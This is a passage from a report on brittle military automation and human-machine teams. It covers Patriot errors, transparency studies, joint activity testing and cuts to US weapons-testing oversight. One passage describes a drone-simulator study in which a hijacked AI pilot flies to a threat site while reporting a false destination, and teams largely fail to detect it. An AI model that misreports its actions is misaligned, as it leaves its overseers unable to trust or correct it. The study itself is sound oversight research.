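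Defending against ballistic missiles is a good reason for Patriot to have an automatic mode, but it does not explain why the Army relied on drills or left known classification errors out of its training. Crews with less time to decide have a greater need to know in advance which classifications are likely to be wrong. According to the CSET study, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the engagement.

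## Which designs help a team notice and recover from a machine's failure?

A person who must confirm an engagement can prevent a mistake only if the equipment shows that the machine may be wrong and leaves the person a useful way to respond. Patriot crews in 2003 could stop a shot but had few ways to influence the steps leading up to it. Other designs let people form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, look at the evidence behind it, or take back one part of the work while the machine continues with the rest.

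### Proposals, options and critiques

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank displays by how assertive they are. The least assertive display shows data without marking any of it as important. More assertive ones highlight some of the data, recommend an action, interrupt the user, or block further work until the user meets some condition. The most assertive systems take over. They advise designers to use assertiveness sparingly, because a forceful interruption can do great harm when it is misleading. This advice applies to every AI tool, because they class any software that filters data or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive.

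In the flight-planning experiment described earlier, the software proposed a route and pilots then judged it. With a critiquing aid, the officer drafts a plan first, and the software then points out possible problems, such as a leg that passes within range of a known missile site. If the software is wrong, the officer has already studied the map without its influence. In a 1999 experiment by Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues, blood-bank technologists made fewer mistakes identifying antibodies when software critiqued their work than when the critiquing was switched off.

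Making a judgement first does not fully protect people. The West Point cadets identified each aircraft before they saw the AI's advice, and wrong advice still misled some of them. Critiquing also takes time because somebody has to make the plan, so it suits a planning staff with hours to work better than a missile crew with seconds to act.

A critiquing aid can also fail by not flagging a problem. Suppose an aid compares a strike plan with a list of protected sites, and the list omits a school. The aid will not flag the school, and the planner may take the lack of a warning as approval. The designer can reduce this risk by having the aid show what it checked and how old the list was.

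Offering several options leaves the choice with the person, but the options may all be wrong for the same reason. If a storm forecast is wrong, three routes calculated from it will all be unsafe. A more useful design would offer one route that is best if the forecast is right and another that stays safe if it is wrong, and label each with its assumption. Ranking the options brings back some of the danger of a single recommendation, as it did in the target-pairing experiment.

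### What should the machine show?

The psychologist Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed the best-known military answer in 2014. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, describes what an "agent", meaning software that acts with some independence, should show its operator. Its levels follow the parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. On a missile crew's screen they might look like this:

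- Level 1, what the agent is doing and intends to do: it has labelled the track hostile and recommends an engagement.
- Level 2, why: the aircraft has not answered the identification signal and is descending like a missile.
- Level 3, what it expects: the track will reach the battery in 50 seconds, and the chance that it is hostile is 80 per cent.

According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the third level covers the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about these projections.

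*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* tested the model with people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant carried out eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better as transparency increased, without a heavier workload or slower responses.

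This is a good test for brittle automation because the participants had to notice that the machine's reasoning left something out. But an agent that is wrong three times in eight gives people good reason to read its explanations, and a crew whose software makes one mistake in 200 might stop reading them.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar results from experiments with this kind of interface and with another for infantry working with a ground robot. Overall team performance rose with transparency, and people matched their trust more closely to what the agent deserved. The evidence on showing uncertainty is more mixed. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that showing uncertainty did not increase trust any further. According to *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people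 seemed to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. An army that chose displays by soldiers' preferences might therefore reject the better one.

Koen van de Merwe and two colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes that review and his own test of transparency in systems that steer ships away from collisions. Transparency again affected situation awareness and performance but not workload. These results are encouraging, but average performance can improve because people accept good advice more readily, even if they don't catch more bad advice.

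Transparency is the information a system shows while it runs, and explainability is its ability to give reasons for a result, usually afterwards. Schraagen and colleagues compared the two in 2021 by showing 73 people six videos of an automated car, filmed from the driver's seat. One group saw live information about what the car was doing, another received explanations after the event, and a third received both. People with only the live information understood the situation better than either of the other groups. They also trusted the car more than those who received only explanations. Participants never had to take control of the car, so the study did not measure how well they could recover from a failure.

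Explanations after the event could still help in training crews or investigating a near miss. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observes that much explainability research has served AI developers, with far less attention to users. Its committee considered this a particular problem for the Air Force, whose operators often work under time pressure.

### When more information does harm

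Adding detail to a display can undo the benefit of showing an agent's reasoning. In one military experiment, operators became less complacent when they could see the reasoning, but became more complacent again and performed worse when the display also included information that made the situation ambiguous. A person who cannot resolve an ambiguity in the time available may accept the agent's recommendation. In a second experiment, where operators had more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency, and individuals varied a good deal.

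Transparency can also lead people to keep trusting a machine when they should not. In another experiment, people who saw little of a robot's workings lost trust in it when it behaved unexpectedly, while those who saw more did not. Continued trust is useful if the robot's behavior was appropriate, such as avoiding an obstacle, but if the robot had made a mistake, a drop in trust might have been the better response.

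The loss of the Tornado shows how accurate reasons can support a wrong conclusion. A Level 2 display could truthfully have told the battery's crew that the aircraft was labeled a missile because it sent no identification reply and its flight profile matched a missile's. Since both reasons supported the label, the display might have made it more convincing. The crew also needed to know how weak each reason was, because the battery lacked codes and the missile profile was too broad.

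In their heuristics, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that designers show which data only the machine has, which only people have, which both have, and which neither has. They also want the display to reveal when the machine's picture does not match the world, even though the machine cannot detect the mismatch. Designers do this by putting the machine's interpretation beside independent evidence, such as raw sensor data, so that a person can compare them.

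A displayed confidence level is no substitute for that evidence. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles, 10 of them wrongly, and an analyst has time to check 20. If eight of the errors are among the 20 labels with the lowest confidence, the analyst could catch all eight by checking those labels. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the same check will find only two errors on average. If a new decoy produces wrong labels with high confidence, the check may find just one, and the analyst would do better to choose vehicles at random. A confidence display that helps analysts find errors in familiar conditions can therefore misdirect them in unfamiliar ones. A command could guard against this by having analysts check some high-confidence labels as well.

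### Controls that redirect part of the work

Noticing an error helps little if the only remedy is to switch everything off. *RT4T*, a 2015 paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, describes an experiment on how much of a task a person should hand over to a machine. Twenty-four students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in.

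Every student worked at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student controlled every movement of both players. At the second, the agent carried out the movements but the student made the decisions. At the third, the agent also chose which room to search. At the highest, it also decided whether to search or deliver. The agent never made a mistake, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the student not knowing what it was doing.

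Each increase in autonomy made the agent easier to manage but its actions harder to follow and anticipate. At full autonomy, the two players got in each other's way at doors more often, and sometimes both carried a block of the same colour when the team needed only one. When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent of the students chose the third level and 17 per cent chose full autonomy.

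The average completion time was also shortest at an intermediate level, the third of four, but the differences were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues point out that full autonomy was not the fastest level for 83 per cent of the students. This adds little, because with four levels chance alone would give 75 per cent. The experiment is fairly good evidence that autonomy makes a partner harder to coordinate with, but it does not establish that the third level was faster.

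Missile crews and drone operators should have separate controls for each automated function. An operator could then reject the software's label for a vehicle but leave the aircraft to fly itself, or change the search area without taking over the camera. According to the 2025 heuristics, people also need enough time to use this authority. An operator who supervises so many aircraft that the work is impossible without automation will be held responsible for decisions he could not have examined. The researchers cite the Boeing 737 Max as a system that did not yield control to its operators. Its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

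### Confirming a target with a drone

Johnson and Bradshaw's broader method is to design for interdependence, the ways team members need or can use one another's help. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, compares two people lifting a couch, who must lift at the same moment, with two people sharing a hammer, who only need to know when it is free. A designer has to find these relationships before deciding what the machine should communicate. Some help is optional. A classifier can label a vehicle without an analyst, but an analyst who can see the same vehicle may catch the classifier's mistake.

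Suppose that a drone crew has to confirm that a vehicle is an enemy missile launcher. For each part of the task, the designer asks who could check the work or take it over, and what that person would need:

| Part of the task | Who normally does it | Who can check or take over | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the vehicle | Classifier | Drone operator | Video without the classifier's markings |
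| Keep it in view | Aircraft | Drone operator | Separate control of the camera and flight path |
| Identify it | Classifier | Image analyst | Earlier images, and the other labels that nearly fit |
| Look for friendly forces and civilians | Image analyst | Troops nearby, by radio | The vehicle's position, and a warning if contact is lost |

The joint activity graph in the 2022 paper puts this kind of analysis into a form that software can use while the team works. The graph divides an activity into smaller ones and records what information each needs, what it produces, where the result goes and how the results are combined. For example, if the rule for "confirm the target" requires both an identification and a check for friendly forces, a lost radio link will hold up the confirmation. If the rule requires only one of them, a wrong label given with high confidence can be enough to confirm the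 target.

Tracing the information in such a graph can also show when a second opinion is not independent. If the analyst sees only the image that the classifier labelled, both judgments rest on the same evidence. A view from another angle would be a better check. The paper's demonstration, a game of capture the flag between teams of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, concerned how teams adapt and did not require anyone to confirm a real target.

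The fourteen heuristics cover how the display presents the analysis's findings, and are grouped under detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. On the drone crew's screen, the loss of the radio link should look and sound different from routine alerts. The vehicle's movements over the past hour should appear beside its current position, since a suspected launcher that stops at every house may be a delivery lorry. A wide map and a close view should be visible together, so that noticing a danger does not depend on zooming in, as it did for the pilots on the Portland flight. The screen should also show which mode the aircraft is in and what would make it change modes, for example whether it will circle or fly home if it loses contact.

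Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice, after eight practitioners and then another thirteen had used them. This is a sensible way to produce usable advice, but it tests only whether designers can apply the heuristics. The researchers call for empirical evaluation, which would be needed to show whether crews then catch more errors. The National Academies committee likewise found little research or guidance on designing teams to cope at the limits of an AI's abilities.

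### Drone crews whose synthetic pilot failed

Nancy Cooke and her colleagues have studied that situation most directly, in a simulator at Arizona State University. Three teammates, communicating by text, fly a drone to photograph targets. The navigator supplies the route, the pilot flies it, and the photographer needs the right height and speed for each picture. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments in which the pilot was, or seemed to be, a machine.

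In the first experiment, all 20 teams had a human pilot with the same abilities as any other participant, but half of the teams believed the pilot was software because it was labeled "synthetic". Those teams liked their pilot more and reported a lower workload than the others, but they also planned less and were less efficient at their targets.

The second experiment compared ten teams with a real software pilot, ten with an untrained human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who followed a script, asking for information when the team needed to share it. Teams with the software pilot handled unexpected problems about as well as those with the untrained pilot, and the experimenter's teams did better than both. Because the experimenter followed a script, designers could plausibly build the same well-timed questions into a machine.

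The third experiment introduced deliberate failures over ten 40-minute missions. An experimenter played the software pilot, using a limited vocabulary. In some failures a display lost its information, and in others the pilot made a mistake, such as flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. In the last mission, a simulated attacker hijacked the pilot, which flew to a known threat site while reporting a different destination. Teams got better at overcoming display failures over the missions, but they overcame fewer of the pilot's failures and handled the hijacking poorly.

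*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* analyses the messages of 22 teams on missions of this kind. It separates information that people volunteered from information they requested. The averages, in messages per minute, were:

| | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best teams, volunteered | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Weakest teams, volunteered | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
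| Best teams, requested | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Weakest teams, requested | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The best and weakest teams both communicated more when a display failed. When the pilot failed, the best teams increased both kinds of message again, while the weakest hardly changed. Stronger and weaker teams did not differ significantly in the total number of messages they sent, so the best teams were not simply more talkative. A blank display is easy to notice, but a pilot that sets the wrong height may seem to be working normally until somebody compares its actions with what the target requires.

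The comparison is biased toward teams that communicated well. The researchers ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and they had designed the failures to be solved by exchanging information. The results show how teams recovered in this task, but they don't prove that telling a crew to send more messages would help it recover.

Demir and colleagues also argue that successful teams communicated flexibly, in patterns that were neither rigid nor chaotic. The second experiment gives this some support. In the third, they describe the better of two example teams as more rigid, but their measure of repetition was lower for that team (48 per cent) than for the other (54 per cent). The teams differed more clearly in how they communicated during failures. Everyone in the better team communicated frequently during every failure, while the other team's navigator sent no messages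 when the pilot malfunctioned.

Training may help people recover from a machine's failure. In *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, Craig Johnson, Demir and colleagues report a later experiment with 30 teams, in which those trained in coordination were more likely to overcome failures in the automated pilot's reasoning. They caution that the extent of the effect needs more study.

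A designer could build some of this behaviour into the pilot by making it announce its next destination and wait for the photographer before leaving a target. That would probably have prevented the early departures, but it would not have helped with the hijacking, because the hijacked pilot would have announced a false destination. To detect the hijacking, the team needed the aircraft's true position from a source the pilot did not control, and a navigator who routinely compared it with what the pilot had reported.

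## How can brittle team performance be found before a system is fielded?

The Arizona experimenters learned how badly teams handled a hijacked pilot by staging a hijacking. They would not have learned this from normal missions or from testing the software without a crew. Likewise, when armed forces test whether a system is ready for use, a brittle team can pass if the testers leave out the hard cases or the people.

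### Why test people and machine together?

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has concentrated on equipment and neglected how it is combined with its operators. They simulated a ground vehicle crossing an area with mined roads. A drone scanned the road ahead, a person or an AI judged whether it was clear, and either a person or an AI chose the route. The AI was faster than the person, but its performance was less steady and varied greatly with the terrain.

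The researchers kept these abilities fixed and changed only how the two shared the work. In one arrangement, the AI could overrule the person when it was clearly more confident. In another, each judged the terrain it was better at. The arrangement significantly changed the results, and the performance of some combinations did not fall between that of the person alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the mines equally dense changed how some arrangements compared with the others. Separate tests of the person and the AI would not have revealed any of this, and a joint test on a single map could have favoured the wrong arrangement.

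The people in this experiment were also simulated. One followed a rule of requiring more confidence from the AI after the vehicle hit a mine and less after each correct answer. Real soldiers may behave differently, so a simulation like this is better for choosing which arrangements to try with people than for predicting how they will perform.

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) found that human-AI teams performed worse than all-human teams in a virtual-reality task, especially at higher difficulty. People communicated less and were less engaged when one teammate was an AI. This continued even as their opinion of the AI improved, which is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires. The research organisation METR found a similar mismatch in 2025, when software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Newer tools may well save time, but testers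 still need to measure whether they do.

### Joint activity testing

Joint activity testing measures how well people and a machine perform together as cases get harder and the machine's output gets better or worse. Its developers include Morey, Rayo and Woods, who used it in the nursing experiment described earlier. The method has four main steps. A test of software that helps image analysts tell missile launchers from lorries can illustrate them.

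The testers begin by choosing cases of rising difficulty. An easy case might be a clear picture of a launcher in an open field. A hard one might show a launcher under a net beside a decoy, with conflicting radio intercepts and two minutes to decide. Experts should rank the cases before anyone sees the results, so that testers don't call a case unusually hard just because the system failed on it. The hardest cases should go beyond the conditions the software was built for, following the National Academies committee's advice to test how teams cope outside an AI's limits.

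Next, the testers vary the quality of the machine's output at each level of difficulty, because a case can be easy for people and hard for the machine, as some of the nurses' cases were. They can select real outputs that were good, mediocre or wrong, or write wrong ones themselves. Writing them lets the testers study a rare failure without waiting for one to occur, but an invented mistake may be easier to spot than a real one.

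Analysts then judge the cases with and without the software, which lets testers tell whether a case was difficult in itself or the software made it difficult. An analyst who judged the same picture twice might remember it, so testers can give each picture to some analysts with the software and to others without it.

Finally, the testers plot performance against difficulty, with one line for people alone and another for each system. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, calls these Joint Performance Graphs. They can show speed as well as accuracy. Speed matters because a team may stay accurate on hard cases only by taking too long.

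Invented results for two systems, with equal numbers of cases at each level, show what the graph adds to an average:

| Difficulty | People alone | With system A | With system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| 3 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| 4 | 75% | 82% | 91% |
| 5 (hardest) | 68% | 76% | 50% |
| Average | 81% | 86% | 86% |

Both systems raise the analysts' average by five percentage points. On a graph, A's line slopes gently downwards but stays above the line for people alone. B's line is higher than A's for the first four levels, then drops 41 points, leaving analysts 18 points worse off than with no software.

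The testers can learn why by separating the hardest cases that the machine got right from those it got wrong. Suppose they set both machines to be right in half of these cases, and analysts using A were right 86 per cent of the time when the machine was right and 66 per cent when it was wrong, almost as often as when they worked alone. Suppose analysts using B were right 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time in the same two conditions. Both machines made the same number of mistakes on these cases, so B's developers should look at how its display presents wrong answers before they look at its classifier.

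B could still be the better choice for some commands. If only 5 per cent of cases were at the hardest level and the rest were spread evenly, analysts would score about 93 per cent with B and 88 per cent with A. If 40 per cent were at the hardest level, they would score 77 per cent with B, 78 per cent alone and about 84 per cent with A. Buyers who have the whole graph can repeat this calculation for the mixture of cases they expect.

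Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help testers extrapolate to situations they had not tested. The invented results show how extrapolation could fail. If the testers had stopped at the fourth level, a straight line through B's scores would have predicted 89 per cent at the fifth, where B actually scored 50. A graph gives good warning of a gradual decline, but it can reveal a sudden collapse only if some of the tested cases are hard enough to cause one.

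Morey and Rayo also say they have begun applying the method in several areas of health care and intelligence analysis. They give no results from the intelligence work, so the nursing experiment is still better evidence of what the method can find. In an AI Frontiers article with Woods, they write that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities, although each technology had looked impressive when tested alone. Organisations then used the results to decide whether to accept a technology, reject it or invest more in it.

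That is encouraging, but it comes from the people who developed the method. It also doesn't show how well the method separates safe systems from dangerous ones, since the method found serious problems in all of them. The best check would be to follow several systems into service and see whether those whose performance dropped most steeply in testing also had the most serious failures.

The developers acknowledge that joint activity testing takes a lot of planning and expertise, and that it costs more and takes longer than automated tests of an algorithm. People and machines can also interact in far more ways than anyone can test. To reduce the work, the developers are creating software for building test cases and a guide to simpler analysis.

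Testing one system would take roughly 400 judgements. Five levels of difficulty and three qualities of output make 15 combinations, and five unaided conditions bring the total to 20, with 20 judgements in each. Even with that many, if analysts were right in 10 of the 20 cases in one combination, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The testers would need many more judgements to be sure that a drop was real.

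### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases needed to observe a rare failure is easy to calculate if the cases are independent. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of getting through one case without it is 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* cases without it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, testers therefore need:

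1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95

Testers need at least 299 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one case in 100. If the failure occurs in only one case in 1,000, they need 2,995. If testers run 299 cases without a failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That may not be very reassuring for software that labels 1,000 tracks a day, since a 1 per cent rate would mean ten failures daily.

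Testers who see only one failure also learn little about how well crews recover. If the machine fails in 1 per cent of cases, testers would need about 1,570 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least ten failures. This is a strong argument for staging failures, as joint activity testing does. If testers stage 40 failures and crews catch 28, the crews' true success rate is probably between 53 and 83 per cent. Without staging, it would take about 4,000 cases to produce 40 failures. But staged failures cannot show how often the machine will go wrong in service, so testers also need evidence from cases where failures are not staged.

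Test cases are often less independent than they look. A set of 300 pictures might come from 30 scenes, each photographed ten times from nearly the same angle. If the software does equally well or badly on all ten pictures of a scene, the testers in effect have only 30 cases. Their chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of cases is about 26 per cent, instead of 95. Using the same crew repeatedly can cause a similar problem, because the crew's habits affect every result.

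Unforeseen conditions are a more serious difficulty, because the calculation assumes that test cases resemble the cases the team will later face. If an enemy introduces a new decoy after the test, no number of test cases would have revealed the failure it causes. A software update can also make old results unreliable, even if the enemy changes nothing. Certifying a weapon in advance, instead of relying on an operator to correct it, would have the same problem.

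Morey and his co-authors conclude that testing should concentrate on helping people recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted. Every test misses some failures, and developers who patch the one they found and move on can introduce new ones. The researchers don't argue against fixing known faults. The Dhahran clock error, for example, was worth correcting quickly, but the correction would not have helped a crew with the next fault.

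### Looking for failures before there is anything to test

Developers can look for some failures while a system is still a drawing. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for doing so. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point on a project's timeline. The method has five steps:

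1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and in what order.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Make each failure specific to the system.
5. Trace its causes backwards through the diagram and its effects forwards.

The general list comes from looking at each exchange in two ways. The first is to ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. The second is to ask about the output itself. Larwood and his colleagues suggest six questions, which could apply to a missile crew's software as follows:

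| Property | Question for the missile crew's software |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the label acceptable, for each type of aircraft? |
| Bias | Do the wrong labels follow a pattern, such as calling descending jets missiles? |
| Variability | Does the same track always get the same label? |
| Stability | Does a small change in speed or height change the label? |
| Uncertainty | Does the software take account of doubtful data and show how sure it is? |
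| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design conditions? |

One analysis uses the example of an imaginary AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, and the AI recommends a new sequence that the controller cannot understand in time. Tracing backwards from this problem, the analysts find that the possible causes are unusual data at the edge of the AI's operating conditions or a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Tracing forwards, they find that the controller may start to ignore the AI altogether or may follow its recommendations without understanding them.

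This is useful because it shows that one fault can lead to both under-use and over-reliance. The analysts can also look for a later step that limits the damage. For example, software could change a recommendation only when the input has moved well past a threshold, so that the sequence doesn't switch back and forth. Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning the operator when the system nears the edge of its operating conditions, though they admit this edge may be hard to detect. Another suggestion is to monitor operators in service for unusual patterns in how they accept recommendations.

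The method is much cheaper than an experiment and could supply cases to test in one. But its authors, who work for a British engineering company, have illustrated it only with an invented system and have not compared it with other methods. Analysts could apply all six questions to Patriot and still not think of an order that meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another. They also cannot tell from a diagram how often a crew would catch a wrong label.

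### Military guides and measures

The US military has several guides to testing AI with its users. In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published one on what to consider in a test strategy for human systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who will operate and maintain it. The office still listed the guide as a resource in July 2026. It offers separate resources for testing AI models and for testing how AI fits into a larger system. This division makes the work manageable, but teams could miss brittle failures if they test the model on hard cases and the people on easy ones. Teams testing the model should give its worst outputs to the people running the human tests.

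Two later Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, which engineers do while they can still change a design. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust, human-machine teaming and unexpected behaviour among the areas to test, partly to avoid expensive redesign later. *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that run with little or no operator involvement, and calls for evaluating them repeatedly as their abilities grow.

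Testers also need to know what to measure. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that supports the Pentagon's testing office. Their *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* divides the possible measures into three groups. Capability covers what the team brings to the test, such as shared knowledge of the mission and clear roles. Interaction covers how its members work together, including whether they share accurate information, divide their attention sensibly and step in to help one another. Performance covers results, such as success, speed and the quality of decisions.

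The institute's example is a rescue team in which a drone finds survivors, a robot pulls them from the rubble and a medic treats them. Suppose the team saves everyone in a test, but only because the medic keeps noticing people the drone has missed. The team may fail on a day when the medic has more patients. Testers would see this danger if they recorded how often the medic stepped in and how much time she had to spare. Wojton and her colleagues therefore say that mission results alone cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities.

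They list more than 20 measures for the team as a whole and many more for its individual members, so a test director would have to choose. For brittle automation, the most useful are probably how often people intervene, whether their interventions are correct and how accurate their information is. The Army had tested Patriot with crews long before 2021, when the institute wrote that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. The institute's statement is true only under its narrow definition of such teams, which excludes machines used as tools.

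Human readiness levels offer a simpler summary. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, published the scale as a national standard in 2021. Its nine levels match the technology readiness levels engineers use to describe how mature equipment is. At level 5, people have tried prototypes in simulations of part of the job. At level 7, typical users have tested the design in its operational environment with real hardware and software. Level 9 requires successful use in operations, with continued monitoring of how people and system perform.

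A programme manager can use the two scales together to spot a weapon whose technology is nearly finished but whose crew's job nobody has properly tested. Patriot's automatic mode might have fit that description in 2003. But a single number, like an average, can hide brittleness. Two systems could both reach level 7, one after a test on routine cases and the other after a test that included misleading output, so a buyer should ask which cases the users faced.

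### US testing since 2025

Guides are of little use without people to apply them and challenge the results. In the United States, each armed service runs its own operational tests, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests independently and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

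GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise. A pause in work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives these figures from the GAO review:

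| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian positions | 126 authorised | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The cuts explain only part of the fall in the number of programmes. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have found without the cuts. But staff reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which is worrying for air defence because electromagnetic interference produced the false missile that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

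The office appears to have kept its formal authority, because Hegseth's memo told its new head to keep meeting its legal requirements, but its influence has probably declined. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, and Hegseth's order eliminated nearly all of those civilian posts. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the office has enough control over its own staffing, and whether the law should explicitly require it to oversee more types of programme.

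Some new AI systems could receive less attention because the Pentagon wants to field technology quickly. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. In a separate review, GAO found that policies for this route and for major weapons largely left out practices such as involving testers early and repeatedly collecting users' feedback. Those practices would give developers a chance to fix a misleading display before it became expensive to change.

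By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. The risk is real, particularly if a report describes exactly which conditions make a classifier fail. But researchers outside the government can no longer use new reports to check whether the Pentagon tests AI systems with their crews or only on their own.

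Restoring the office's staff would not be enough. The services would also need to act on test results, which the Army did not do when it failed to warn Patriot crews of known classification errors.

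## Can human control make up for brittle automation?

Testing misses some failures, and armed forces do not always act on those it finds. Many governments and campaigners therefore want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop the use of force. According to Wood (2026), the phrase comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it when urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons.

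As a remedy for brittle automation, the standard relies on three premises:

1. An automated weapon will sometimes meet conditions in which it fails.
2. Someone supervising it at that moment can tell that it is failing.
3. That person has the time and the means to stop it.

If all three premises are true, keeping a supervisor will prevent harm. The accidents and experiments described earlier strongly support the first but support the others only in some cases. The nurses did not reliably recognise misleading predictions, and a Patriot crew may have only seconds to act. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person in the loop can be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

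Some versions of the standard are stricter and would never allow a weapon to select and engage targets on its own. Wood calls these "bans in disguise". A ban might be good policy, but it would remove brittle weapons rather than put them under human supervision. It would also leave armed forces free to use software that only recommends targets, as Maven does.

### What counts as autonomy?

The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning either. Schraagen compares definitions from the US Department of Defense, NATO, the human factors researcher David Kaber, and Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who had reviewed 12 others. A gun that defends a warship against missiles, such as Phalanx, meets some of them but not others:

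| Definition | What the system must do | Does the ship's gun qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator | Yes |
| NATO | Pursue set goals without outside intervention, using acquired knowledge and an evolving picture of the situation | Perhaps |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Change its own internal states to reach a goal, without another agent's direct intervention | No, in Schraagen's view |
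| Kaber | Keep working in its environment, need no help, and set its own goals | No |

Schraagen thinks Taddeo and Blanchard's definition describes a system that learns, and that commanders would reject such a system as unpredictable. But the wording he quotes doesn't require a system to be able to change its own rules, so a gun that keeps updating its estimate of a missile's position might qualify. Depending on the definition, a ban on "autonomous weapons" could cover guns developed in the 1970s or no weapon now in service.

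Kaber's definition of autonomy is the most useful for thinking about brittleness. It requires a system to have viability, independence and self-governance in a particular setting, so a system can be autonomous only inside its competence envelope. A self-driving car, for example, may be viable in Arizona sunshine but not in a harsh winter.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen concludes that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no person is fully rational. He takes the comparison from Herbert Simon, whose theory of bounded rationality holds that real problems are far too complex for the human mind to solve completely. People therefore build a simplified model of their situation and act rationally within it, usually settling for a good enough option instead of the best one.

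By analogy, a system with "bounded autonomy" acts on its own only within a simplified model of the world. Schraagen relaxes each of Kaber's requirements. The system may keep a limited set of functions working for a limited time. It depends on settings people chose earlier and pursues goals people gave it.

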